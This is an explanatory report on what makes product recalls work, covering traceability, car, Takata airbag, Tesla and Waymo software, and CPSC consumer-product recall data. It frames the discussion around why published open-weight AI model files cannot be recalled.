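# Why product recalls depend on traceable products, and why released AI model weights cannot be recalled

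## What does a recall need in order to work?

A product recall is an organised effort to repair, replace, refund, retrieve or disable products that users already have. A maker usually starts one after learning that something it sold can hurt people, and in many places a regulator can order one if the maker does too little. The practice includes vehicle recalls, consumer-product recalls, and drug recalls and withdrawals. End-of-life notices, which announce when a software maker will stop supplying fixes, are loosely related.

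AI developers now publish some of their models as files that anyone can download and copy. If one turns out to be dangerous, people will want to recall it, and whether they could depends on what a recall requires.

### Recalls and their neighbours

Legal definitions differ on whether a recalled product has to be returned. The European Union's general law on consumer product safety, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), defines a recall as any measure aimed at the return of a product that consumers already have. The US Code of Federal Regulations uses a broader definition for the food, medicines and other goods that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees. It defines a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that breaks the law badly enough for the agency to take legal action. A correction leaves the product where it is and can be a repair, a new label or the monitoring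 of patients.

*Policy guidance on maximising product recall effectiveness* (Burdon and Gupta, 2020), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also leaves the choice of remedy open, but its definition of a recall includes notifying consumers. *Consumer product recall* (2013), guidelines from the international standards body ISO, uses "recall" for every kind of corrective action, on the grounds that the public and the media recognise the word. This broad sense suits a comparison with software, since a maker can repair a program without customers returning it.

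Four other measures are easy to confuse with a recall. One is a warning, which gives people information but doesn't involve returning or repairing the product. In EU law, a "safety warning" is information consumers need to use a product safely, for instance that a heater must stand a metre from the curtains.

A stop-sale order forbids sellers from supplying more units but does nothing about those already in people's homes. The nearest term in EU law is "withdrawal", a measure that keeps a product in the supply chain from reaching the market. The US FDA uses "market withdrawal" differently, for a firm's removal or correction of goods it has already distributed when there is a minor violation or none, such as in routine stock rotation. If the goods never left the firm's control, the US term is "stock recovery".

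Finally, revoking an approval removes a legal permission. Once a regulator has revoked a medicine's approval, nobody may lawfully sell it as an approved product, but the packets already sold remain in people's homes.

The European Commission's *Recall process from A to Z* (2021), a guide for businesses and national authorities, describes recalling products from consumers as a last resort, after measures such as withdrawal and warnings. A recall is also the hardest of these measures to carry out, because it needs the cooperation of everyone who bought the product, whereas a stop-sale order needs that of sellers, whom the maker or the regulator can often name.

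### The seven conditions

Suppose a maker has sold 200,000 kettles of one model and learns that 10,000 of them, from two production batches, contain a switch that can overheat. (The kettle and all its numbers are invented.) To deal with every dangerous kettle, and to know that it has done so, the maker needs seven things:

1. Identification of the affected units. A batch number on the base of each kettle shows whether it is one of the 10,000.
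2. Records of who holds them. The shop kept the names and email addresses of the people who ordered the kettle.
3. Contact with the holders. The email arrives in an inbox that the buyer still opens.
4. Compliance by the holders. The buyer stops using the kettle and sends it in, although it still boils water perfectly well.
5. A remedy that works. The new switch does not overheat.
6. A count of what remains. The maker can subtract the repaired and scrapped kettles from the 10,000 and see how many are still in kitchens.
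7. An end to new supply. Shops clear the affected kettles from their shelves, so nobody buys one next week.

Burdon and Gupta's guidance is similar. The factors it suggests for judging a recall include whether anyone can trace the product through the supply chain, whether customer data exist, how the firm communicated, how easy the remedy was and how many units are still in circulation.

Some of these conditions are stricter than others, and one can sometimes substitute for another. A maker without records of its buyers can still make a public announcement. Williams (2018), in *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report*, a staff document of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, found that recalls with direct notice, meaning a letter, email or call to a known holder, have worked best. But an announcement reaches some people, and EU law requires a widely publicised notice whenever a firm cannot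 contact all the affected consumers directly. With direct notice, the maker identifies the affected kettles from its own files. An announcement leaves this to the owners, who have to turn their kettles over and read the base, so the marking must be something an ordinary person can find and understand.

Owners' compliance is the condition a maker can control least. Burdon and Gupta attribute much of the non-response to ordinary inertia and to owners deciding that returning the product is more trouble than the compensation is worth. To encourage compliance, the EU regulation bars firms from using words such as "voluntary" and "precautionary" in recall notices, because they make the danger sound smaller. It also normally entitles consumers to choose between at least two of three remedies (repair, replacement and refund) and requires the firm to pay for shipping.

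Some products let a maker avoid most of this. Burdon and Gupta mention connected devices whose makers can fix a defect through a software update or switch the device off remotely. These devices have an update channel, a working connection through which a maker can change or disable a product already in use. The kettle has no update channel, but where one exists, it can serve as both contact and remedy, and the holder may not have to do anything. It cannot reach a device that its owner never connects to the internet, so Burdon and Gupta want such tools to supplement other methods.

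Stopping new supply becomes harder across national borders, even though it involves businesses and not households. Burdon and Gupta report cases in which a product recalled in one country was still on sale in another, including online.

### Why the steps multiply

Contact, compliance and remedy come one after another, and each loses some of the units that got through the step before. That gives a simple formula:

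share corrected = share of holders contacted × share of those who act × share of their remedies that work

As an illustration, suppose 10,000 people each own one of the recalled kettles. The maker reaches 90% of them (9,000), 75% of those send in the kettle (6,750), and the repair works on 90% of the kettles sent in (6,075). The share corrected is 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.9 ≈ 0.61. Each step succeeds at least three quarters of the time, but 3,925 dangerous kettles remain: 1,000 whose owners never heard about the recall, 2,250 whose owners heard and did nothing, and 675 whose repair failed.

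Each share in the formula is a share of the people who remain after the previous step, so the multiplication holds even if the steps are not independent. For example, the owners who are easiest to reach may also be the most willing to act.

The share of units corrected can never be higher than the smallest factor. If a maker can contact only a fifth of its customers, whether directly or through an announcement, at most a fifth of the units will be corrected, however good the repair. A given improvement also helps most at the weakest step. Raising the share who act by ten points, from 0.75 to 0.85, lifts the total to about 0.69, while raising the share contacted by ten points, from 0.9 to 1, lifts it to about 0.68. The difference is small here because the factors are close together. When one factor is near zero, improving the others barely raises the total.

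The other four conditions are not factors in the calculation, but they affect its result. Identification and holder records largely determine how many holders the maker can contact. The maker uses the count of what remains to decide whether to stop or send another letter. For FDA-regulated products, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Recall status reports* calls for the recalling firm to report how many holders it notified, how many answered and how many units it can account for. New supply adds to the total number of faulty units. If shops sell another 500 faulty kettles during the recall and none comes back, the corrected share falls from 0.61 to 0.58, even though no one did worse at any of the three steps.

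The remaining danger may be small even if only a small share of kettles is corrected, because some owners will have thrown theirs away years ago. Burdon and Gupta therefore warn against judging a recall only by the share of supplied units that are returned, and recommend also looking at disposals and later injuries.

### Three levels of traceability

Identification and holder records both depend on traceability. ISO's definition covers tracing a product forward through the supply chain to the user and back to its history and origin. How far a recaller can trace a product in either direction depends on how precisely its marking identifies it. GS1, the organisation behind the barcode standards used in shops, separates three levels of identification in its *Global Traceability Standard* (2017).

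With model-level marking, every kettle of one design carries the same code. The maker can use the code only to tell that design from others, so if 10,000 of 200,000 kettles are defective, it has to recall them all or ask every owner to look inside. GS1 acknowledges that model-level marking provides some transparency but does not consider it real traceability.

Items that a factory made together share a lot number, which lets the manufacturer limit the recall to the two bad batches without notifying the other 190,000 owners. Avoiding unnecessary notices is useful because Burdon and Gupta name recall fatigue as one reason people ignore them. But two kettles on the same pallet can have the same lot number and end up in different countries. GS1 observes that a manufacturer typically doesn't know the routes that individual items take.

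If every kettle has a serial number, the maker can trace each one to its buyer, record when it has been repaired, and count how many are left. Serial numbers can also make the recall smaller. If the factory logged which switch went into which kettle, and only 4,000 of the 10,000 got a bad one, the maker doesn't need to contact the other 6,000 owners.

Finer marking costs more. Firms often mix the levels, for example by putting a serial number on each item and a lot number on the case it ships in. EU law requires a type, batch or serial number, or some other element that identifies the product, so manufacturers have considerable choice in how finely they mark.

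A product's number helps locate its owner only if someone has recorded where the product went, though. GS1's minimum is that each business can name its direct suppliers and direct customers, which lets an investigator trace a product one firm at a time. If someone bought a kettle with cash, the investigator can trace it only as far as the shop.

### AI models as products

The part of an AI model that matters for a recall is its weights, a large file of numbers. The NTIA, a US government agency that works on telecommunications and information policy, explains that the weights hold what the model learned in training and determine its output for a given input. Anyone who has the weights, standard software and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Many developers therefore keep the weights to themselves and offer a hosted model, which runs on company servers. Users reach it through a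 website, an app or an API (a connection through which one program sends requests to another). An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download. People often call these models "open source", but most come without the data and code used to train them.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that a developer can publish a hosted model's weights later, but cannot close the model again once they are public. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that itself publishes open-weight models, so this admission does not come from opponents of openness. With its model GLM-5.3, Z.AI let vetted security partners test the model first, then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights last. Until that last step, the company could still have decided against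 publishing them. The stakes are higher because open models are not limited to weak ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, puts the best open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones.

People can modify downloaded weights and pass them on. A user can train the model further on new data (fine-tuning), store its numbers less precisely to shrink the file (quantization), cut some of them out (pruning), or merge several models into one. The result is a derivative, a new file with different numbers, and the NTIA notes that making one typically takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. Most people find models and derivatives on a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face that stores the files for others to download. A hub can delete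 a file, but people who already have it can still share it by other means. Some releases never depended on a hub. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass files directly to one another.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, states that "once released, model weights cannot be recalled", and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, uses nearly the same words. That may well be right as a summary. But a recall depends on seven separate conditions, and a developer or regulator cannot learn from this summary which of them are missing or whether anyone could supply them. A file may meet some of them. GS1's definition of a traceable object explicitly includes digital objects, but its case for serial numbers relies on a numbered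 object being in only one place at a time, and a download creates a second copy elsewhere while the original stays where it was.

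## How does a vehicle recall find the cars?

Cars are easier to trace than the kettles because each one has a unique 17-character vehicle identification number (VIN), and a government office keeps a register of who owns it. A carmaker that discovers a fault can therefore look up the names and addresses of the affected cars' owners. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees recalls and publishes data on the results. About fifteen months after a remedy becomes available, carmakers have repaired roughly six in ten recalled cars.

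### From the defect to the letter

A recall starts when the maker or NHTSA decides that a vehicle has a safety defect or doesn't meet a federal safety standard. The maker must tell NHTSA about a defect within five working days, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Opportunities to Improve Repair Rates for Recalled Vehicles* (2024). The maker's report under 49 CFR Part 573 identifies the vehicles, summarises the problem and sets out a plan for fixing them free of charge.

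Next, the maker has to find the owners. It knows the VINs from its production records but often doesn't know who has the cars now, because it sold them through dealers and many have changed hands since. US law requires the maker to notify the registered owner if it can reasonably find the name and address in state records or elsewhere. According to NHTSA's report to Congress, *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), most makers buy registration data from companies that collect it from the states' departments of motor vehicles (DMVs), and add any phone numbers and email addresses that their dealers have. A federal privacy law restricts the use of DMV records but permits it for recalls.

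The purchased data have gaps. Some states collect several postal addresses for an owner, along with phone numbers and emails, while others supply only one address. If a toll road authority has a newer address than the DMV, the data company's software may not be able to determine which one to use.

NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015), the text of Part 573, also requires the maker to keep a list of owners with each car's VIN and repair status. The maker could not keep such a list using batch numbers alone.

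Another rule, 49 CFR Part 577, requires the maker to write to owners by first-class mail within 60 days of its report. If the remedy isn't ready by then, the maker has to send an interim letter, and a second letter once the remedy is available. The owner usually takes the car to a dealer, who repairs it for free. First-class mail doesn't confirm delivery, so the maker learns that a letter wasn't delivered only if it comes back. One maker that used certified mail, which tracks delivery, found that around 45% of owners with unrepaired cars might not have been getting its notices. NHTSA has proposed that makers also notify owners electronically.

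Federal law doesn't require private owners to have the repair done, and NHTSA can't force them to. The law forbids dealers to sell new cars with an open (unrepaired) recall and rental companies to rent out cars with one, but dealers may generally sell used cars with one. If the maker sent the recall letter to the previous owner, the buyer may never hear about the defect.

Meanwhile, the maker reports its progress to NHTSA for eight quarters, and then once a year for three years.

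### How many cars makers repair

NHTSA turns these reports into a completion rate:

completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

"Remedied" includes cars that a dealer inspected and found to need no repair, as well as cars returned to inventory. Suppose a maker recalls 100,000 cars, learns that 5,000 have been scrapped or are abroad, and repairs 60,000. Its completion rate is 60,000 ÷ 95,000, or about 63%. If it had not learned about the 5,000, the rate would be 60%, even though the same number of dangerous cars would be on the road.

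The count of missing cars can be wrong in both directions. A wreck that nobody reported stays in the calculation and lowers the completion rate. A maker can also write off a car that is between owners, which raises the rate. According to NHTSA's 2026 report, one organisation found that makers had mislabelled as many as half of the vehicles in transit as unreachable. The agency can't independently check the makers' figures for repairs or write-offs.

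The most detailed results come from NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025). It covers 3,297 recalls of light vehicles (cars, SUVs, minivans and light trucks) from 2010 to 2022, involving 336 million vehicles, with each vehicle counted once for every recall it was part of. NHTSA used each recall's completion rate from the fifth quarterly report after the remedy became available, even where later figures existed, so that a recall wouldn't look more successful just because its maker had reported for longer.

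The annual rates give large recalls more weight. For instance, Fiat Chrysler had a 2020 recall of about 700 vehicles with a completion rate of 100% and another of about 3,000 with a rate of 86%. The plain average of the two rates is 93%, but the weighted rate is 89%, which is the share of all the vehicles in the two recalls that the company fixed.

On this measure, the major makers remedied 61% of the vehicles they recalled over the whole period. The yearly figure ranged from 52% in 2015 to 69% in 2022, and for 2018 to 2022 as a whole it was 62.1%. NHTSA's 2026 report gives 65.8% for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. The two reports cover different years and probably different groups of vehicles, so the higher number isn't evidence that recalls have improved.

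These rates combine two steps in a recall, contacting the owner and getting the owner to act. They don't measure whether the repair worked, so a car with a faulty new part counts as remedied until someone notices the fault and starts another recall.

### What age and delay do

NHTSA looked at thirteen factors that might predict a recall's completion rate. The three most useful were the age of the oldest vehicle in the recall, the maker, and the time between the maker's report and the remedy. The use of words such as "death", "injury" or "fire" in the description of the risk was not among them. NHTSA points out that even a recall for a wrong tyre-pressure label might mention a crash, so such words are a poor measure of danger, and the result doesn't prove that owners are indifferent to it.

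The effect of age is easy to see in the completion rates for recalls of different years:

| Oldest model year in the recall | Recalls of 2018 | Recalls of 2020 | Recalls of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 74.6% | 71.8% | 42.1% |
| 2017 | 85.5% | 72.3% | 72.8% |
| 2019 | 92.2% | 84.8% | 80.1% |
| 2021 | – | 93.8% | 78.7% |
| 2023 | – | – | 84.9% |

In recalls whose oldest cars were 2015 models, makers fixed 74.6% of the vehicles in 2018, when those cars were about three years old, but only 42.1% in 2022, when they were about seven. Age probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the rate for the newest cars also fell, from 92.2% to 84.9%. The age groups are also rough, because makers report one total per recall, and a recall in the 2015 group may consist mostly of newer cars. An appendix to the same report gives slightly different rates for the same groups (71.0% and 37.6% for the 2015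 group) but shows the same trend.

NHTSA suggests that the reason is the owner's connection to a dealer. New cars go back to the maker's dealers for servicing and warranty repairs, and those dealers know the original buyer. Older cars are worth less, go back to these dealers less often and change hands more. In some older recalls, up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles get a new owner or a new address every year, so the data a maker buys for one mailing can be out of date by the next.

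Even when the vehicles were at most four years old, 552 of 2,515 recalls had completion rates below 75%.

Slower recalls also tend to have lower completion rates. Makers that notify owners of an available remedy within 60 days can expect to fix about 80% of the vehicles, compared with about 50% when the remedy takes a year. The delay itself plausibly causes some of this difference, because an owner whose first letter offers no repair may lose interest before the second one arrives. But the slow recalls include many of the airbag recalls described below, which involved old cars as well as a shortage of parts, so a faster remedy would probably raise completion by less than 30 percentage points.

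Even when NHTSA's statistical model used age, maker and delay together, it came within ten percentage points of the true rate for only about 61% of recalls. The agency has no data on owners' incomes, where they live or how dangerous they think the defect is, though it believes these factors matter a lot.

### Takata: when the registration records ran out

The largest test of the recall system involved airbag inflators made by the supplier Takata. Their propellant degrades over years of heat and humidity, which can make the inflator explode in a crash and throw metal at the people in the car. By January 2024, GAO reported 27 deaths and more than 400 injuries in the US, and the recalls had grown to cover 67 million airbags in cars from 19 manufacturers.

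The owners of the oldest cars are the hardest to find in a recall, and the Takata defect made this problem much worse because those cars had the most dangerous inflators. Replacement parts were also scarce. NHTSA's *The State of the Takata Recalls* (2017) describes a programme, begun in November 2015, that scheduled repairs for the most dangerous cars first.

John Buretta independently monitored the Takata airbag recalls under an agreement between NHTSA and Takata. His *Update on the State of the Takata Airbag Recalls* (2018) found that DMV data combined with good communication generally gets a recall to between 50% and 60% completion. After that, most of the remaining cars have bad records. When canvassers in Houston and South Florida went door to door looking for the owners of older recalled cars, nearly half of the registration records they used did not identify the right owner. In 80%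 of those cases the owner had sold the car, and in the other 20% the owner had moved.

That error rate applies to older cars in the Takata recalls, and records for newer cars are probably better. But in the group that mattered most, letters could reach the owners of at most about half the cars, unless the wrong recipients passed the message on.

In response, the makers looked for better records. They bought data from oil-change shops, parts stores, auctions and licence-plate-reading services, which may have more recent records of a car than the DMV does. Buretta recommended updating the owner data for older vehicles at least every three months. One maker that bought a new set of DMV data found that 30% of its owner information had changed within a year. The number of makers that refreshed their data rose from three to sixteen in the year before the 2018 report.

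For the oldest cars in the riskiest areas, makers with a thorough data strategy had completion rates 23 percentage points higher than other makers. Buretta treats the data as a cause of the difference. The data probably did contribute, but each maker chose its own strategy, and those that paid for better data may also have made more phone calls or given their dealers better incentives.

Finding the owners wasn't enough, because many misunderstood the recall letter or didn't trust it. In interviews and focus groups, some thought the airbag might merely fail to inflate. Others thought the letter was a scam or a sales pitch. In a 2018 survey by the monitor's team, 40% of owners gave inconvenience as the main reason for not dealing with a recall. Makers responded with plainer warnings and Spanish translations, and some offered loan cars or sent mechanics to owners' homes.

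Messages from someone other than the maker often worked better. NHTSA's 2026 report has several examples:

- Letters from state DMVs produced repair rates two to three times those of the makers' own notices.
- One maker's joint mailing with an insurer had a completion rate 350% higher than its usual communications.
- In Virginia, about 37,000 emails to toll-account holders led to completion rates eight to ten times higher than other outreach.
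- One maker worked with an auction house and repaired about 90% of the cars with open recalls that passed through it.

The first three are ratios, and the report doesn't give the rates they started from, so even an eightfold increase could leave a very low response still low. In a later programme, NHTSA paid four states to notify owners of open recalls when they renewed their registrations. The states sent notices about 9.5 million open recalls, and nearly 2 million repairs followed, or about one repair for every five notices. Some of those owners would presumably have had the work done anyway, but without a comparison group it is impossible to know how many.

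By January 2024, according to GAO, the makers in the Takata recalls had reached a completion rate of "almost 80 percent". That is well above the 50% to 60% that recalls usually reach using registration data, and especially good for cars of this age. Reaching it took years of work by NHTSA, the monitor and 19 manufacturers, and the remaining fifth still amounts to millions of airbags. Most recalls get far less effort. NHTSA reports that many makers haven't voluntarily adopted the extra data sources because the data are expensive and can be unreliable.

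Australia did better by banning the registration of unrepaired cars, which in effect made the repair compulsory. NHTSA reports a completion rate of 99.9% for the affected vehicles there. Germany also withdraws the registration of cars whose owners ignore a recall. NHTSA warns that the burden of such a policy would fall most heavily on people with older cars, who tend to have lower incomes, and on households with few other ways to get around.

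### Recalls over the air

Some cars can receive software updates over their own internet connection. If the defect is in the software, or if new software can compensate for it, the maker can fix the car without a dealer appointment. The maker must still follow the same legal procedure, which includes a report to NHTSA, letters to owners and quarterly counts. NHTSA officials told GAO that a growing number of recalls could be handled this way.

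Two large recalls by the electric carmaker Tesla show how quickly such a remedy can spread. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) covers a recall over controls that did too little to prevent misuse of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026) covers a recall over software that might not detect an unlatched hood. The filings don't record how Tesla delivered the remedies, but the company announced an over-the-air update in both cases.

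| Recall | Vehicles recalled | Remedied, first report | Remedied, fifth report | Remedied, eighth report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23V838 (Autopilot) | 2,031,220 | 1,821,966 (89.7%) | 1,998,849 (98.4%) | 2,007,492 (98.8%) |
| 24V554 (hood) | 1,849,638 | 1,662,188 (89.9%) | 1,829,620 (98.9%) | 1,836,632 (99.3%) |

Tesla began notifying owners of the hood recall on 22 September 2024. Its first quarterly report on the recall, for the quarter that ended eight days later, listed nine in ten cars as remedied. Most of these owners probably had the new software before they read about the recall.

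At the fifth report, both recalls had completion rates above 98%, compared with 61% in NHTSA's data for the major makers. The update channel explains only part of that difference. Tesla's cars are newer than the average recalled car, and NHTSA puts the usual rate for vehicles up to three years old at around 87%. Tesla also had a remedy ready early, which is associated with higher completion in any kind of recall. The channel's effect is probably around ten percentage points for new cars. It could be much larger for old ones, because a car's internet connection doesn't depend on a correct postal address.

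Comparing Tesla's recalls with each other removes some of these problems. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025 includes twelve Tesla recalls that had reached their eighth quarterly report. The five largest, with about 29,000 to 1.1 million cars each, all had completion rates of at least 96.5%. The other seven, with fewer than 16,000 cars each, ranged from 69.4% to 88.7%. This pattern would fit large recalls that needed only software and small ones that needed a mechanic, but the list doesn't show the type of remedy. NHTSA also warns against comparing recalls with each other because parts shortages and delays affect some of them.

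These reports don't always show how fast a remedy spread. A third Tesla filing, NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V092* (2026), concerns a loss of power steering assistance. Tesla didn't submit the first quarterly report until July 2025, four months after it began notifying owners, and that report already lists 375,483 of 376,241 cars (99.8%) as remedied. The next report has the same count.

The count of cars still without the remedy is also imperfect. Across all the reports on the Autopilot recall, Tesla listed no cars as scrapped, stolen, exported or unreachable. It is hard to believe that none of the two million cars was wrecked in two years. The 23,728 cars without the remedy at the end probably include some that no longer exist and some that haven't connected to the internet. Tesla may know which are which, but the public filing doesn't separate them.

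An internet connection can also help when the repair does need a mechanic, because some makers now show recall notices on the car's screen. In a typical system, according to NHTSA, the message appears when the driver starts the car and comes back every seven days until the driver dismisses it. If the recall is still open after 90 days, the cycle begins again. The notice reaches whoever is driving, even if the car has been resold.

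### The school buses that Waymo's cars passed

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless cars. Its recalls are unusual because it operates the cars itself. In December 2025 it recalled the software in 3,067 of them because they sometimes drove on past a school bus while children could still be getting on or off.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of the defect. The software already had a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo knew of twelve traffic citations for this and no collisions.

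Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports. On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule. It updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December.

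Every car already had the remedy by the time this recall became official. Waymo owned all the cars and could see which software each one was running, so it didn't have to find owners or persuade them to accept the remedy. It told NHTSA that it therefore didn't need to send any letters. In the formula for the share of units corrected, contact and compliance were both 100%, so the result depended only on whether the remedy worked.

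Violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes one in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up children and queried a remote human assistant about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

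The immediate cause here was different from the one in the recall. The car had stopped and signaled for help, and a person gave it the wrong answer. Waymo's update may have fixed the fault it was written for without preventing every other way a car can pass a school bus, which puts children in the same danger whatever the cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall's remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

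A query isn't a finding that the fix failed, and the update may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, and close to a year has passed since then. The number of violations per school bus encountered could therefore have fallen sharply even as the total grew. But the incidents show that updating every car did not end the problem, which can't be seen from a completion rate of 100%.

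Waymo could also have kept its cars off the road at certain times. The Austin school district had asked it to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. In an email on 24 November 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused to suspend service because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient.

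In later recalls Waymo did restrict its cars. In 2026 it found that they might drive into standing water on faster roads. While it developed a remedy, it tightened the weather limits on where they could operate and updated their maps. All affected vehicles had this interim update by 20 April, according to a letter from NHTSA. After problems around freeway construction zones, Waymo limited freeway driving until it could find the causes, according to its report to NHTSA. It began updating the software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. Waymo can keep its own cars parked, much as a company that runs a hosted model can switch it off, whereas a maker that has sold its cars and can't update them remotely can only ask the owners to stop driving them.

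## Why do most recalled consumer products never come back?

Nobody keeps a register of who owns a toaster, so its maker usually has to announce a recall and hope that the owners hear about it. A car's new owner has to register it with the state, but a toaster can pass from a shop to a buyer to a neighbour without leaving any record.

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees recalls of most household goods. Its staff analysed several years of cases and found that firms had refunded, replaced or repaired only about 6% of the recalled products that consumers already had.

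### How CPSC runs a recall

Firms that make, import, distribute or sell a consumer product must tell CPSC immediately if they learn that it breaks a safety standard or has a defect that could seriously hurt people. CPSC also hears about hazards from hospitals and consumers. According to GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), an audit of how the agency deals with defects, staff then investigate and make a preliminary decision on whether the product poses a substantial hazard. They negotiate a corrective action plan with the firm, monitor how it is carried out, and close the case once they think the firm has done enough. A firm can speed this up by proposing a recall itself through the Fast Track programme.

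CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop* (2017), the transcript of a public meeting with companies and consumer groups, describes what a recall plan usually contains. The firm stops selling the product, notifies its distributors, retailers and known customers, announces the recall to the public, and offers a free remedy. Retailers block the product at the checkout so that cashiers can't sell it by mistake, and search their store-card and warranty records for buyers. The firm should destroy the products it takes back.

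After that, the firm is supposed to report every month on how many products it has corrected, but many firms don't. GAO looked at recalls that CPSC closed between February 2016 and May 2020 and found that only about 61% of firms had filed more than three quarters of their reports. A quarter of firms had filed fewer than half. In one case, CPSC heard nothing for ten months and then got a single report for the whole period.

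CPSC also checks on recalls itself, by visiting shops or contacting consumers, but it averaged fewer than nine checks per recall. The number of checks had little to do with the danger. For example, staff assigned 70 checks to a recall of 1.9 million products with 27 reported injuries, and 11 to a recall of 1.5 million products with 30 injuries and the same hazard rating.

CPSC can order a recall if a firm refuses, but it rarely does so. The firm has a right to a hearing first and can challenge the result in federal court. Between 2010 and 2020, the agency brought six cases to force a recall. Most took more than a year, and one took almost seven. The product can stay on sale during the case unless CPSC gets a court to stop it. So the agency has a strong reason to settle for a plan the firm will accept, even if the remedy is less generous than staff would like.

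### Where the 6% comes from

At the 2017 workshop, Carol Cave, a deputy director in CPSC's compliance office, presented an analysis of 865 closed defect cases. It left out recalls of products that broke a mandatory standard. Cave dated the cases to fiscal years 2013 to 2016, but Williams's later staff report on the workshop dates them to 2014 to 2016. Cave's dates are probably right, since she mentioned a 2013 recall that had affected the results.

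Across all levels of distribution, firms had corrected about 65% of the products, compared with 6% of those that consumers had bought. Most of the corrected products must therefore have been unsold. Suppose 700 of 1,000 recalled kettles are still in warehouses and shops, and 300 are in people's kitchens. If the firm corrects 90% of the unsold kettles (630) and 6% of the sold ones (18), it corrects 648 of the 1,000, or about 65%. The split is invented, but 90% is roughly the rate that Cave gave for manufacturers' own stock in 2016. Even manufacturers and shops don't reach 100%, because some goods get lost or stolen and some firms never update their first count of the stock.

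The rates among consumers varied a great deal:

| Group of products | Share of consumers' units corrected |
|---|---|
| All products | about 6% |
| Price under $20 | 4% |
| Price $1,000 to $4,999 | 15% |
| Price $10,000 or more | about 32% |
| Recalls with a press release | 6% |
| Recalls in which the firm could contact nearly all buyers | about 50% |

The effect of price is not surprising, since few people will mail back a $15 mug for a refund. But expensive products are also more likely to come with a delivery address, a warranty or a dealer who remembers the buyer, so better records may explain part of the price effect.

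These averages seem to give every unit equal weight, so a few enormous recalls can dominate them. Without one recall of 1.6 million units, the rate for products costing $1,000 to $4,999 would have been about 33% instead of 15%. The overall 6% may therefore reflect big recalls of cheap goods more than the typical recall.

Cave also reported lower correction rates for products that staff had judged more hazardous than for the less hazardous products in Fast Track cases. Fast Track firms volunteer their recalls, so the difference may simply reflect that they are more cooperative and better organised.

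### When the firm knows its customers

CPSC publishes two kinds of recall notice. If a firm can contact all or nearly all of its buyers, and gives CPSC the list, it can use a "recall alert", which doesn't need wide publicity because the firm writes to or calls the buyers itself. Otherwise the firm and CPSC issue a joint press release and hope that journalists report it. These firms still contact the customers they know about, but they often know about very few.

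The 50% and 6% in the table are the rates for these two kinds of recall. Direct notice surely explains some of the difference, but the products also differ. Walt Sanders, a consultant who had once worked at CPSC, told the workshop about a recall of cracked bicycle frames that cost $8,000 each. The company had a list of all 425 buyers and feared that a press release would hurt its brand, so it notified them directly and offered to fix the frames. People who own such expensive frames are likely to want them fixed, however they learn of the recall.

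Two recalls of personal emergency transmitters, which people use to call for help, had very high correction rates for the same mixture of reasons. Each recall involved roughly 200,000 devices. The firms had contact details for the users, and the users had an obvious reason to replace a device that might not work in an emergency.

Even when a firm could contact nearly every owner, it corrected only about half of the products, mainly because the other owners didn't act. If owners in the press-release recalls had been equally willing to act, the 6% correction rate would mean that the news reached only about 12% of them. They were probably less willing because their products were cheaper, so the news probably reached more than 12%. CPSC doesn't know how many consumers hear about a recall and ignore it.

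Recall alerts also cover very few products. The rate for all consumers' products is about the same as the rate for press-release recalls alone. If alerts, which have a rate of 50%, made up more than a few percent of the total, the overall rate would be noticeably higher.

### Cards in the box

In 2008 the US Congress tried to improve customer records for durable infant and toddler products, such as cribs, strollers and high chairs. Manufacturers must now supply a postage-paid registration card with each item, keep a record of everyone who registers, and permanently mark each item with its model and date of manufacture.

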